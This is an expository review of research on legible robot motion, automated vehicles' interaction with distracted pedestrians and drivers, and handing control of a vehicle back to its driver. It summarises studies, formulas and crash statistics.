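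Movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer would expect of a robot whose goal they already know. Legibility instead depends on how likely the goal seems given the path. In the example, driving straight to the door is more predictable, but swinging out is more legible. A path can also be both, as Goyal and colleagues point out. A robot heading for one end of a corridor can drive straight there, because that path would make no sense if it were going to the other end.

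The formula puts no limit on exaggeration. With two goals, swinging further from the wrong one always raises the score, however long the path becomes. Observers eventually start to think that the robot is broken or going somewhere else, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap how inefficient the path can be. They tested seven caps with 297 people, who each watched a video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which goal it was heading for. People recognised the goal sooner as the cap rose from its lowest value to 40, but raising it further did not help. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement, and confidence was higher with a cap of 40 than with either the direct path or a cap of 320. The more extreme paths also made people more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

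### Movement from the observer's position

An exaggerated movement is only useful if it looks exaggerated from where the person is. If a robot arm swings to the right to show it is reaching for the right-hand bottle, someone sitting beside the robot may barely see the difference. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) project the path and the goals onto a flat picture of what the observer sees, and score the path there. From the side, the further bottle appears higher in the picture, so the arm exaggerates its upward movement instead.

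They also account for obstacles that hide part of the path. The observer can't see exaggerated movement behind an obstacle, so the robot moves fairly directly there and exaggerates more where it is visible. In tests with videos of a moving dot, people recognised the goal better when the path allowed for a hidden area (94 people, p = 0.010) or a side view (196 people, p = 0.040). The paths all took the same time and had the same path cost, so the improvement did not come from a longer detour.

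The results for a simulated robot arm are less encouraging. Viewers guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the movement suited their viewpoint, compared with 20% when it did not. If they had only two objects to choose from, as in the paper's opening example, even 44% would be below the 50% expected from random guessing. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that for some viewpoints the arm's movement may not be enough to show the goal, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

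A robot crossing a room may also be outside the person's field of view for much of its journey. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, replace the weight on early movement with a weight on visible movement. For a field of view of 120°, the weight is

$$V = \max\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{60°},\; 0\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the robot and the centre of the person's view. A robot straight ahead counts fully, one at 30° counts half, and one beyond 60° doesn't count. The calculation also stops assuming that the observer remembers the path so far. It uses only the robot's starting point, its current position and the possible goals, so movement that nobody saw cannot influence the guess.

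Taylor and colleagues showed 300 people videos of a robot waiter, filmed from five seats at a restaurant table. Viewers moved a slider to show how sure they were that the robot was coming to their table or another one. For the seat with the worst view, tailoring the robot's path to that seat raised the visible share of the journey from 25% to about 44%. For the two worst seats, viewers also stayed correct throughout a longer final part of the journey. Tailoring did not help in seats that already had a full view, and paths tailored to one seat were often less clear from the others.

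The tailored paths also caused more hesitation. When the robot was coming to the viewer's own table, viewers in the worst seat became unsure again an average of 0.59 times per journey on the tailored path, compared with 0.34 on the ordinary legible path. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a sharp turn near the end made the robot look as if it would drive past. Their formula uses the robot's position, while many viewers said they had judged the robot by the direction it was moving.

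*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) uses a robot's direction of movement to show where it is going. The planner predicts the path an observer would expect the robot to take to each possible goal, then chooses movement whose direction resembles the path to the real goal and differs from the others. It ignores any part of the path outside the person's 120° view, penalises leaving that view, and replans when the person's head turns. In a test, 132 people watched videos of a robot approaching either them or someone else. On a scale where 1 means that everyone guessed correctly throughout, the legible paths scored between 0.75 and 0.85 and ordinary ones between 0.5 and 0.6. The difference was clear in the first half of the journey but had disappeared by the third quarter. The researchers warn that the planner can make a robot zigzag to avoid resembling a path to the wrong person.

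These formulas are still rough models of what people infer. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, asked 640 people to guess the goals of a robot arm from eight hand-designed movements, then compared the guesses with the scores from ten legibility formulas. Most correlations were around 0.5 in size, and several had the wrong sign because the formulas penalised long paths. The one formula that closely matched people's guesses used those guesses in its calculation. *SLOT-V* (2022), by the same researchers, proposes a neural network that could learn from such guesses, although they trained it on scores from existing formulas.

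The viewpoint and field-of-view corrections account for what a person could see. The viewers in these tests had nothing to do but watch the robot, so the results don't show how well the movements would work for someone eating or reading. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving viewers a distracting task.

### A number for inattention

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a number, $\tau$ (λ in the paper), which divides the costs in the observer's calculation:

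$$P(g \mid \text{path}) = \frac{e^{-C(g)/\tau}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-C(g')/\tau}}$$

$C(g)$ is the cost of the observed movement if the robot's intention is $g$. A small $\tau$ describes an attentive person, who becomes confident of the robot's intention from a small difference in cost, while a large $\tau$ describes a distracted person, who remains unsure given the same difference.

Suppose a robot could pass on the left or the right, and the cost of its movement so far is 1 lower for passing on the right than for passing on the left. At $\tau = 0.5$, the observer's confidence that it will pass on the right is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88. At $\tau = 5$, it is $1/(1 + e^{-0.2})$, or 0.55, little better than a guess.

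This is a reasonable model of someone who half-watches the robot, but not of someone who has never seen it. However large $\tau$ is, the modelled person still takes in every movement and learns a little from it, so a planner could compensate by exaggerating the robot's movements more. At $\tau = 5$, a cost difference of 10 brings the observer's confidence back up to 0.88. But no amount of exaggeration helps a walker who has not looked up from a phone. A large $\tau$ could also describe someone who watches closely but finds the robot hard to understand, and that person needs a different kind of help.

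A planner could deal with this by combining $\tau$ with an awareness estimate. If $a$ is the probability that the person has noticed the robot, and an unaware person would have no better than an even chance of guessing the side, the expected confidence is

$$a\,P(g \mid \text{path}) + (1-a) \times 0.5$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.5$, this gives $0.3 \times 0.88 + 0.7 \times 0.5$, or 0.61. Even the clearest possible movement would raise it only to 0.65. Exaggerating the movement would therefore help little, and the planner could instead have the robot get the person's attention first or go round them.

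### Signalling a destination or a side

Legibility research has usually treated a robot's intention as its destination. In a corridor, people can usually see which way a robot is going but need to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues compared signalling the destination with signalling the passing side, using 45 participants in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Participants played factory inspectors who walked between boards at each end, putting coloured stickers on them, while a wheeled robot drove the other way. A gong marked the start of each crossing so that they met the robot head-on. The robot's top speed was 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking pace.

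Each person made six crossings with each of five controllers, the programs that steer the robot. One had no legibility term and only avoided collisions on its way to the other end. Another signalled which end it was heading for. A third signalled a passing side picked at random and kept to it. The adaptive-side controller predicted the person's course and signalled the side they seemed less likely to take. *Social Momentum* reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from how the person and robot were moving around each other.

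The researchers repeatedly calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept the same speed and direction. They counted a conflict as resolved once this distance stayed above 0.8 metres. The table shows how long before the closest approach the conflict was resolved, what share of the avoidance the robot did, and how people rated it on nine-point scales.

| Controller | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence | Discomfort |
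|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

The three controllers that signalled a side resolved conflicts earlier than the other two, and people changed speed less abruptly with them. Signalling the destination was no better than having no legibility term, which makes sense because a robot shows most clearly that it is going to the far end by driving straight there. Participants complained that the robot signalling its destination "ignored my location".

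People rated the two controllers that responded to their movement as significantly more competent than the rest. Signaling clearly did little to improve a robot's rating if it stuck to an inconvenient side. The random-side controller scored the same as the one with no legibility term, and one participant said it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

Signalling early seems to help even when the robot chooses the less usual side. In 69% of encounters, the two passed on the same conventional side, so part of the benefit might have come from choosing the side that people expect. But the random-side robot followed that convention only 51% of the time and still resolved conflicts much earlier than the robot with no legibility term, which followed it 76% of the time.

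The timings are weaker evidence that people understood the robot. Goyal and colleagues interpret an early resolution as a sign that the person had worked out where the robot would pass. But the predicted distance also grows when the robot swerves, even if the person has understood nothing. The robot did less than a quarter of the avoidance, so people were clearly responding to something, but they may just have walked into the space it left free. When asked whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go, they gave similar answers for all five controllers. Some may have thought the question was about its destination, which was obvious in every case. The researchers also chose the timing measure after seeing no difference in these answers.

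### Passing people who are listening to something else

The second study tested the two best controllers and the one with no legibility term on distracted people. Another 45 participants did the same sticker task while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering multiple-choice questions about it on a phone. They reported about twice the mental demand of the first group (8.58 versus 4.14 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly (0.96 versus 1.11 metres per second).

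Legible movement still helped. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum and 1.78 seconds before it with the adaptive-side controller, compared with 0.81 seconds without legibility. All these differences were significant. People also changed speed less abruptly with the legible controllers, although only the improvement with Social Momentum was significant.

Their ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without thinking about what the robot intends. Peripheral vision detects motion well, which fits this explanation, but the study didn't record where people were looking. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could easily conclude that legible movement makes no difference to distracted people.

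In statistical tests, the researchers found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any controller. They had expected legibility to help more under distraction, because distracted people would need clearer signals. Social Momentum's lead over the controller without legibility was 1.54 seconds when people were distracted and 1.35 seconds when they were not. The advantage in smoothness was larger among faster walkers, but this came from an exploratory analysis in which the overall interaction was not significant.

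The distracted participants were a separate group, and people were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, because the researchers reused the first study's results for the undistracted group. That group had also encountered two extra controllers. These differences may help explain why conflicts unexpectedly ended earlier in the distracted group with all three controllers, even the one without legibility. Slower walking accounts for only a small part of the difference. The comparisons between controllers are more reliable because each participant encountered every controller in their study.

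None of the controllers adapted to the person's attention, and Social Momentum, the most successful one, does not use the formula that contains $\tau$. The study therefore supports using legible movement around distracted people, but does not test whether modelling their inattention improves it. The distraction was also mild. Listening leaves the eyes mostly free, and 91% of participants answered every question correctly. Everyone also knew that a slow robot would come towards them after each gong, whereas someone reading a message while walking down the hospital corridor has no such warning.

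The planner from Tadano and colleagues gives distracted walkers more room. In a test with 12 graduate students, it produced a larger maximum sideways deviation than a planner with a fixed margin in ten cases. Eight participants recognised the difference even while distracted (p = 0.050). Tadano and colleagues argue that the robot was easier to understand because it always moved away in the same direction. That is plausible, but the group was very small, and people can notice that a robot keeps its distance without knowing where it will go next.

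### Lights, gaze and sound

Robots can also signal their intentions directly, for example with turn signals. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in which participants did not understand a robot's turn signal, and it did not help, although most people know such signals from cars. In a hallway 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide, the robot always turned left, although people usually pass on the right. It began its turn only 2.75 metres from the person, too late for anyone to get out of the way by watching its movement, so only the light could prevent a conflict. Some participants may have taken a light on one side as an invitation to pass there.

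*Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019) compares two ways for a robot in a hallway to show which side it will take: a turn signal and an animated head that looks towards that side. The head led to fewer conflicts between the robot and people. People constantly use each other's gaze to judge where others are going, so they don't have to learn what the robot's gaze means.

However, a robot's head has to face where the robot is going. The robot waiter in the restaurant videos did not turn its face towards the table it was serving, and some viewers were surprised when it looked at them on its way to someone else. When asked how they would make their own path clear as a server, 156 of the 300 viewers mentioned eye contact or gaze.

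Lights and gaze still require the person to look at the robot, as do the displays that some developers have put on the outside of automated vehicles. A flashing light may catch the eye of someone reading a phone, but they would have to look up to find out what it means, and even then they might not know. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), the simple signal for "my path is blocked" is a pulsing red light, much like the one for an error. The study's more explicit signals use a small humanoid robot that turns its head, points and announces "Turning left," but only the announcement would reach someone who is looking down.

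A robot can also use sound to get a person's attention, then a visible signal to show them what to do. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot delivered cups to people absorbed in a typing test. The robot made a short sound when it arrived. In some deliveries, it then showed which of two cups to take, either with a picture or by bowing slightly and turning to bring the right cup closer.

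The hospital robot could similarly make a sound while the walker still has time to react, and already be on one side of the corridor when they look up. Its position would then be clear at a glance, whereas someone who saw only part of an exaggerated swing might think the robot was turning out of the corridor. But the sound would disturb patients and staff who are not in the way, and a walker wearing earbuds, as Goyal and colleagues' participants did, might not hear it.

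## Automated vehicles among distracted pedestrians and drivers

A robot in a hospital corridor can stop within a step or two if it misjudges a passer-by, but a car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres a second. The car also has less information about the pedestrians ahead, who are strangers and often far away or partly hidden, and its cameras can rarely make out their eyes. The drivers behind it may be looking elsewhere when it brakes.

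### Judging a pedestrian's attention from a moving car

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes two seconds to reach a pedestrian standing at the kerb 28 metres ahead. From the car, a head 15 centimetres wide spans 0.3°. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across 60° shows it about ten pixels wide, which may be enough to tell a face from the back of a head but not to see where the eyes are pointing.

Researchers mostly study this problem with two collections of video filmed from cars. Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) has 346 clips of pedestrians near the road. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such collections, JAAD's labels record whether each pedestrian crossed, whether they looked at the approaching vehicle and how they responded to it. The same team later made Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE), which has almost ten times as many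 frames, includes the car's speed, and separates the intention to cross from crossing itself.

*TrajFusionNet* (2025) points out that PIE was filmed only in Toronto and in clear weather, so it can't be used to test how well a system copes with umbrellas and hoods. The full version of JAAD includes 2,100 extra pedestrians who are away from the road and not crossing, and a system can classify them correctly without judging anyone's attention.

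In tests on the JAAD dataset, it was easier to tell whether someone was looking from a picture of the head than from one of the whole body. The improvement was slight because the heads were not marked and their positions had to be estimated. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026) describes a newer dataset with separate boxes around faces and bodies. The paper also describes a face detector that gives a probability $a$ that the person is looking. In training, the penalty is $-\ln a$ if the person is looking and $-\ln(1-a)$ if not. For someone who is looking, the penalty is therefore about 0.1 when $a = 0.9$ and 2.3 when $a = 0.1$.

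This probability is only a starting point for estimating awareness, because people can look at a car without noticing it. Other cues are weaker. Shoulders show which way a person is facing but not whether they are reading. A phone is about half as wide as a head, so in the example it would cover five pixels. Phone users tend to walk a little more slowly, but many other people walk slowly too.

Many systems predict whether a pedestrian will cross without first estimating the pedestrian's attention. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) uses 0.53 seconds of observation to predict whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later, and *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) uses almost the same observation and prediction periods. One second is very little warning, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time, which is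 about the distance it needs to stop when braking hard.

Half a second of video is also too short to test fairly whether attention helps predict crossing. In a clip that short, someone who checked the road two seconds ago and went back to their phone looks the same as someone who never checked. Even a clear look at the car is ambiguous, because people look before they step out and also before they decide to wait. Attention could therefore add little to the accuracy of crossing predictions and still matter a great deal for safety. The pedestrian most at risk is about to cross and hasn't noticed the car, and a crossing prediction alone doesn't distinguish that person from one who has seen the car slow down.

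If there is time, the car can slow a little and watch for a reaction, much as a merging car can test whether another driver is paying attention. None of these methods helps with people the car can't see. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries.

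### How surprise affects response time

An automated car also needs to predict how quickly other drivers will respond to what it does. Engineers have often used fixed response times, such as 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal like brake lights. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that no fixed time can be right. In earlier experiments with a braking car ahead, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the gap between the cars explained 88% of the variation. It is also often unclear when to start measuring the response time. When a car brakes for a red light, the driver behind expects the brake lights and may not need to respond to them at all.

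The Waymo researchers instead start with what the driver expects. Someone following a car on a clear road believes it will keep going, so its image should stay about the same size. If it brakes, its brake lights come on and its image starts to grow, which researchers call *looming*. The mismatch between this evidence and the driver's expectation is the *surprise*. As surprising evidence builds up, the driver's belief shifts from "it will keep going" to "it is braking". Once the belief passes a threshold, the driver brakes or swerves. With a low threshold, the driver responds quickly but sometimes needlessly.

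Surprising evidence builds up quickly when the car ahead brakes hard and slowly when it brakes gently. To measure this, Engström and colleagues marked the first surprising sign in each event and the moment when the gap was clearly closing, which they defined as looming of 0.05 radians per second. The time between the two is the *ramp-up time*. They fitted a line to 36 real crashes and near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 people's everyday driving:

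$$\text{response time} = 0.63 + 0.47 \times \text{ramp-up time}$$

A ramp-up time of 0.7 seconds gives a response time of 0.96 seconds, and a ramp-up time of 3 seconds gives one of 2.04 seconds.

The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so the formula explains only about 30% of the variation in these drivers' response times. It did better on the average response times in four simulator studies, where it explained 62% of the variation. But that test has only four data points, and in the study with the slowest ramp-up, the formula predicted 2.36 seconds when drivers took an average of 3.16.

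Marking events by hand is slow, so Engström and colleagues also outline an automatic version. A neural network predicts where another vehicle will be in one second, and the surprise $s$ depends on the probability $P$ that it gave to what the vehicle actually did:

$$s = -\ln P, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = k\,s(t) - c\,A(t) + \text{noise}$$

A movement with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. $A$ is the accumulated evidence, $k$ sets how strongly surprise adds to it, and $c$ makes old evidence fade. The driver responds when $A$ reaches the threshold. The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated car cutting in from the next lane.

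Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, use accumulating surprise to predict both what drivers do and when they do it. Their simulated driver keeps to a plan until there is enough evidence that the plan no longer suits the situation, then looks for a new one. It also cannot perceive very slow growth in the size of a car's image, so it responds later to a distant car. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. With the same settings, the model closely matched people's responses to a car that fails to give way at a junction.

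### The delay from looking away

The 36 events used to fit the formula involved only unimpaired drivers with their eyes on the road ahead. Engström and colleagues removed 14 events in which the driver was looking away because they wanted a benchmark for automated cars. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) use this attentive driver in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes and find that Waymo's system had a lower risk of serious injury in every event. A demanding benchmark is appropriate for that purpose, but a car predicting how the driver behind it will respond also has to allow for drivers who are impaired or looking away.

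In the surprise model, distraction slows the change in belief. A simple extension of the formula gives a rough estimate of the delay, assuming a driver takes in nothing about the car ahead until they look back at the road. With a ramp-up time of 2 seconds, an attentive driver responds 1.57 seconds after the first surprising sign. A driver who looks back one second after that sign has one second of ramp-up left and responds after 1 + 0.63 + 0.47, or 2.10 seconds. A driver who looks back after three seconds responds after 3.63 seconds.

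The first second of looking away therefore adds only about half a second to the response time, because the evidence is stronger by the time the driver looks back. Once the evidence stops getting stronger, each further second of looking away adds a full second. Real delays are probably longer, since this calculation assumes that drivers give the road their full attention as soon as they look up from a message.

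### Crashes from behind

Companies in the United States have to report crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 of these crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes involving automated light vehicles, such as cars, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind.

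This figure does not by itself show that people find automated cars hard to follow. A car that almost never runs into the vehicle ahead will be the one in front in nearly all of its rear-end crashes, even if other drivers hit it no more often than they hit anyone else. To find out whether drivers hit automated cars more often, researchers have to compare how many times per mile automated and human-driven cars are hit from behind.

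*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares crashes of Waymo cars operating without a human driver with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same four urban areas, leaving out motorways. The Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the Waymo crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The table shows rear-end crashes between two vehicles.

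| Role in the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Vehicle behind ran into it | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended each other, but this estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval narrowly includes no difference. The data therefore provide no evidence that Waymo cars are more likely to be hit from behind. The comparison is rough because nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. It also can't be extended to other companies because they don't publish enough mileage data.

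Wiacek found that when another vehicle ran into the back of a driverless car, the driverless car had already stopped in 78% of cases, was moving at a lower steady speed in 13% and was slowing down in 9%. These figures may understate the role of braking, because a car that has already stopped may still have surprised the driver behind. One *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a Waymo car in a queue at a pedestrian crossing. It moved forward, then stopped again for a flashing red light, and the car behind ran into it. The driver behind may well have seen the Waymo car set off and expected it to keep going, but a count like Wiacek's would include this crash among those where the driverless car had already stopped.

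The clearest evidence that unexpected braking is dangerous comes from Zoox, another robotaxi company. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after two motorcyclists ran into Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes motorcyclists. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the vehicles might brake hard when a cyclist entered a nearby crossing or a motorcyclist approached rapidly from behind. Braking is the wrong response to a motorcyclist behind the car because it leaves the rider less room to stop. Zoox updated the software in all 258 vehicles.

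The response-time formula helps show why hard braking is so risky when the driver behind is distracted. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind stops in time only if its driver's response time is shorter than the time gap between them. Formal safe-distance rules use the same comparison. With a gap of 1.3 seconds and a ramp-up time of 0.7 seconds, an attentive driver responds after 0.96 seconds and stops in time, but a driver who looks back at the road after one second responds after 1.63 seconds and hits the car ahead.

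An automated car can often avoid surprising the driver behind by slowing down earlier and more gently, though some emergency stops are unavoidable. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes that automated cars could calculate surprise while driving. A planner could then penalize braking that the driver behind wouldn't expect, especially when that driver is close. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian would have to be far greater, so that the car still brakes hard for a child in the road.

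### The case for external displays

Pedestrians also have to predict what an automated car will do, with no driver to wave them across. An *external human-machine interface* (eHMI) is a light, symbol or text on the outside of the car that shows what the car is doing or about to do. *eHMI for All* (2026) argues that displays help most when a car starts to slow, because slowing could mean that the car is yielding, approaching cautiously or unsure what to do. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that people were more willing to cross when a vehicle signalled that it would yield. People also preferred vehicles with displays, and older adults found the displays more useful than younger adults did.

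A display may be especially useful to distracted people who only glance at the traffic. A car 1.8 metres wide, 25 metres away and approaching at 7 metres per second forms an image about 4° wide, which grows by about 0.7° during a half-second glance. If the car has slowed to 4 metres per second, the image grows by about 0.4°. That difference is hard to judge in half a second, but people can read a lit sign in one glance.

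However, a person who acts on the sign alone hasn't checked that the car is slowing. The type of distraction also varies between studies. In the virtual-reality experiment from *eHMI for All*, the distraction comes from other road users, such as pedestrians standing about 8 metres away. A phone is a different problem because it keeps someone's eyes off the road.

### When people rely on a display

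Pedestrians can often manage without a display. In *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (2024), 30 people wearing virtual-reality headsets crossed more often when a slowing vehicle was yielding to them, and they could identify its intentions from its movement. The 2024 review also concludes that people still rely on vehicle movement to decide whether to cross.

Displays can weaken this habit. *External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* describes an experiment in a simulator that projects a street around the participant. One group saw the display come on before the car began to brake, and another saw it come on afterwards. Participants trusted the car more when it had a display, and those who saw the display early stepped out sooner. When the display later failed for the first time, 35% of the participants in these two groups walked into the road.

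The two groups did not differ significantly in this respect, so delaying the signal until the car is braking may not stop people from relying on it. The 35% does not estimate what would happen on a street, because participants could not be hurt in the simulator and had come to expect the display to be right. But a reliable display would teach people on real streets to expect the same.

People may also misinterpret a display that is working correctly. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024) compares a display that signals a car's intention with one that shows only its state. When a car slowed with the state display on, participants repeatedly assumed it would yield. They still rated the two displays equally well. After a car failed to yield, participants' trust fell sharply and took some time to recover. They soon went back to crossing as before, however, so people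 may depend on a car that they say they don't trust.

A display also applies to only one vehicle. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) examines how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on streets with several lanes, where someone who follows the nearest car's signal could step in front of another car. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) tests a display that reads "WALK" when the car is yielding and "DON'T WALK" when it is not. The word "WALK" implies that the whole road is safe, which the car may be unable to detect, whereas "STOPPING" would describe only the car.

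That display comes on only when the car's and the pedestrian's intentions seem to conflict, instead of whenever the car is within 25 metres. This would reduce the number of signals on a busy street, but the system would have to correctly predict what the pedestrian intends. If it fails to predict that someone is about to step out, that person gets no signal.

Displays are easiest to justify as confirmation for a pedestrian who can already see a car slowing down. Engineers could connect the display to the brakes so that it cannot signal yielding while the car keeps its speed. A display is harder to justify as a substitute for slowing early and visibly, which may also help traffic flow, according to the 2024 review. Early, gentle braking helps even pedestrians who have never learned what the display means, and it gives the driver behind more time to respond.

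### Delivery robots on the pavement

Small delivery robots share the pavement with people who may be unable to see or hear them. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that these robots too often fail to follow the rules of the road or pavement. Even a robot that follows the rules could misjudge a blind pedestrian's awareness. If it estimates awareness from head direction, it will count a blind person who is facing it as having seen it. That person also can't use a display or a carefully shaped path to work out where the robot is going. A deaf pedestrian may see a robot ahead but miss the chime of one coming from behind.

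A robot cannot reliably tell from a person's appearance whether they can see or hear. Because the robot is light and slow, it can plan as if nobody has noticed it, which would be impractical for a car in traffic. It should also wait at the edge of the pavement, because stopping in the middle would put it in the way of someone using a white cane.

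## Returning control of a vehicle to its driver

The driver of an automated car may be reading when the car reaches the limits of what it can handle. Under conditional automation, the car then issues a *takeover request*, a signal for the driver to resume driving. The *time budget* is the time from this request to when the driver must have control. *Takeover time* is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate control action.

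Researchers often set the time budget for taking over at seven seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). At 130 km/h, a car covers about 253 metres in seven seconds and 361 metres in ten. Suppose a car at that speed is 253 metres from a crashed lorry when it signals its driver to take over. If the driver starts to brake after 3.25 seconds, the car has 135 metres left and needs 130 to stop with firm braking at 5 m/s².

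### From the request to understanding the road

The handover starts with a sound, message or vibration and continues after the driver has begun to steer or brake. Its stages can overlap, and a driver who has completed one may still lack important information.

| Stage | What researchers or the car can measure | What the driver may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Request | When the signal starts | That the car has asked for anything |
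| Eyes to the road | When the gaze leaves the screen and reaches the road | Which vehicle ahead is the problem |
| Hands to the wheel | When the hands touch the wheel | Whether to brake or steer |
| First control action | Often a 2° turn of the wheel or a brake pedal pressed by 10% | Whether the next lane is free |
| Recovery of situation awareness | Answers to questions, or how well the person drives afterwards | What other drivers will do next |

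Drivers move their hands to the wheel almost by reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites research in which this step took about the same time in different situations. The review therefore measures takeover time up to the first conscious steering or braking input, because that time depends more on how the driver interprets the scene.

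Drivers may brake or steer before they understand the situation. A driver who hears an alarm and sees brake lights, for example, may brake hard without knowing how close the car behind is. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) mention several studies in which drivers who had little time to take over or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

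Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, assessed speed and quality separately in 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in reflexive actions. Takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, or how capable the driver felt minus how demanding the task seemed. But the drivers rated their awareness and capacity after each takeover, so those who had done well may have given themselves higher ratings.

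### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment in which the request to take over was a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry.

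The researchers compared conditions within the same study where they could, and fitted a statistical model to all the data. The model's baseline takeover time is 2.15 seconds. This is for an urgent situation with an audible request, in which the driver is doing a visual task without holding a device and no other road users affect the choice of action.

| Change | Average difference within studies | Model estimate |
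|---|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device | +1.33 s | 2.15 s rises to 2.71 s |
| Driver is doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | 1.95 s rises to 2.15 s |
| Other traffic is present | +0.49 s | 2.15 s rises to 2.58 s |
| Request uses sound (within studies, compared with a visual signal alone) | −1.41 s | 2.66 s falls to 2.15 s |
| Driver is taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Not included |
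| Driver has more time | +1.35 s | 2.15 s rises to 2.75 s at medium urgency and 3.43 s at low urgency |

The effects in the model multiply. For the first and third rows, the estimate is

$$T = 2.15 \times 1.26^{h} \times 1.20^{r}$$

where $h$ is 1 if the driver is holding a device and $r$ is 1 if the driver has to consider other road users. Someone holding a phone in traffic would take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or 3.25 seconds, which is the figure in the example of the crashed lorry.

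Holding a device slows a takeover so much partly because the driver has to put it down. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and process the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a fixed screen as a safer alternative.

Tasks that occupy only the ears or the mind had no clear effect on takeover time. In one study in the 2026 review, the average takeover time of younger drivers with no other task rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.14 to 0.38 seconds, depending on the traffic.

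The evidence on traffic is mixed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that takeover times fell by 10.8% with each increase in traffic volume. However, studies with heavy traffic may also have differed in other ways, such as how urgent the situation was. Zhang and colleagues' result is more convincing because it relies on comparisons within individual studies, which avoid much of this problem, although it rests on five studies at most.

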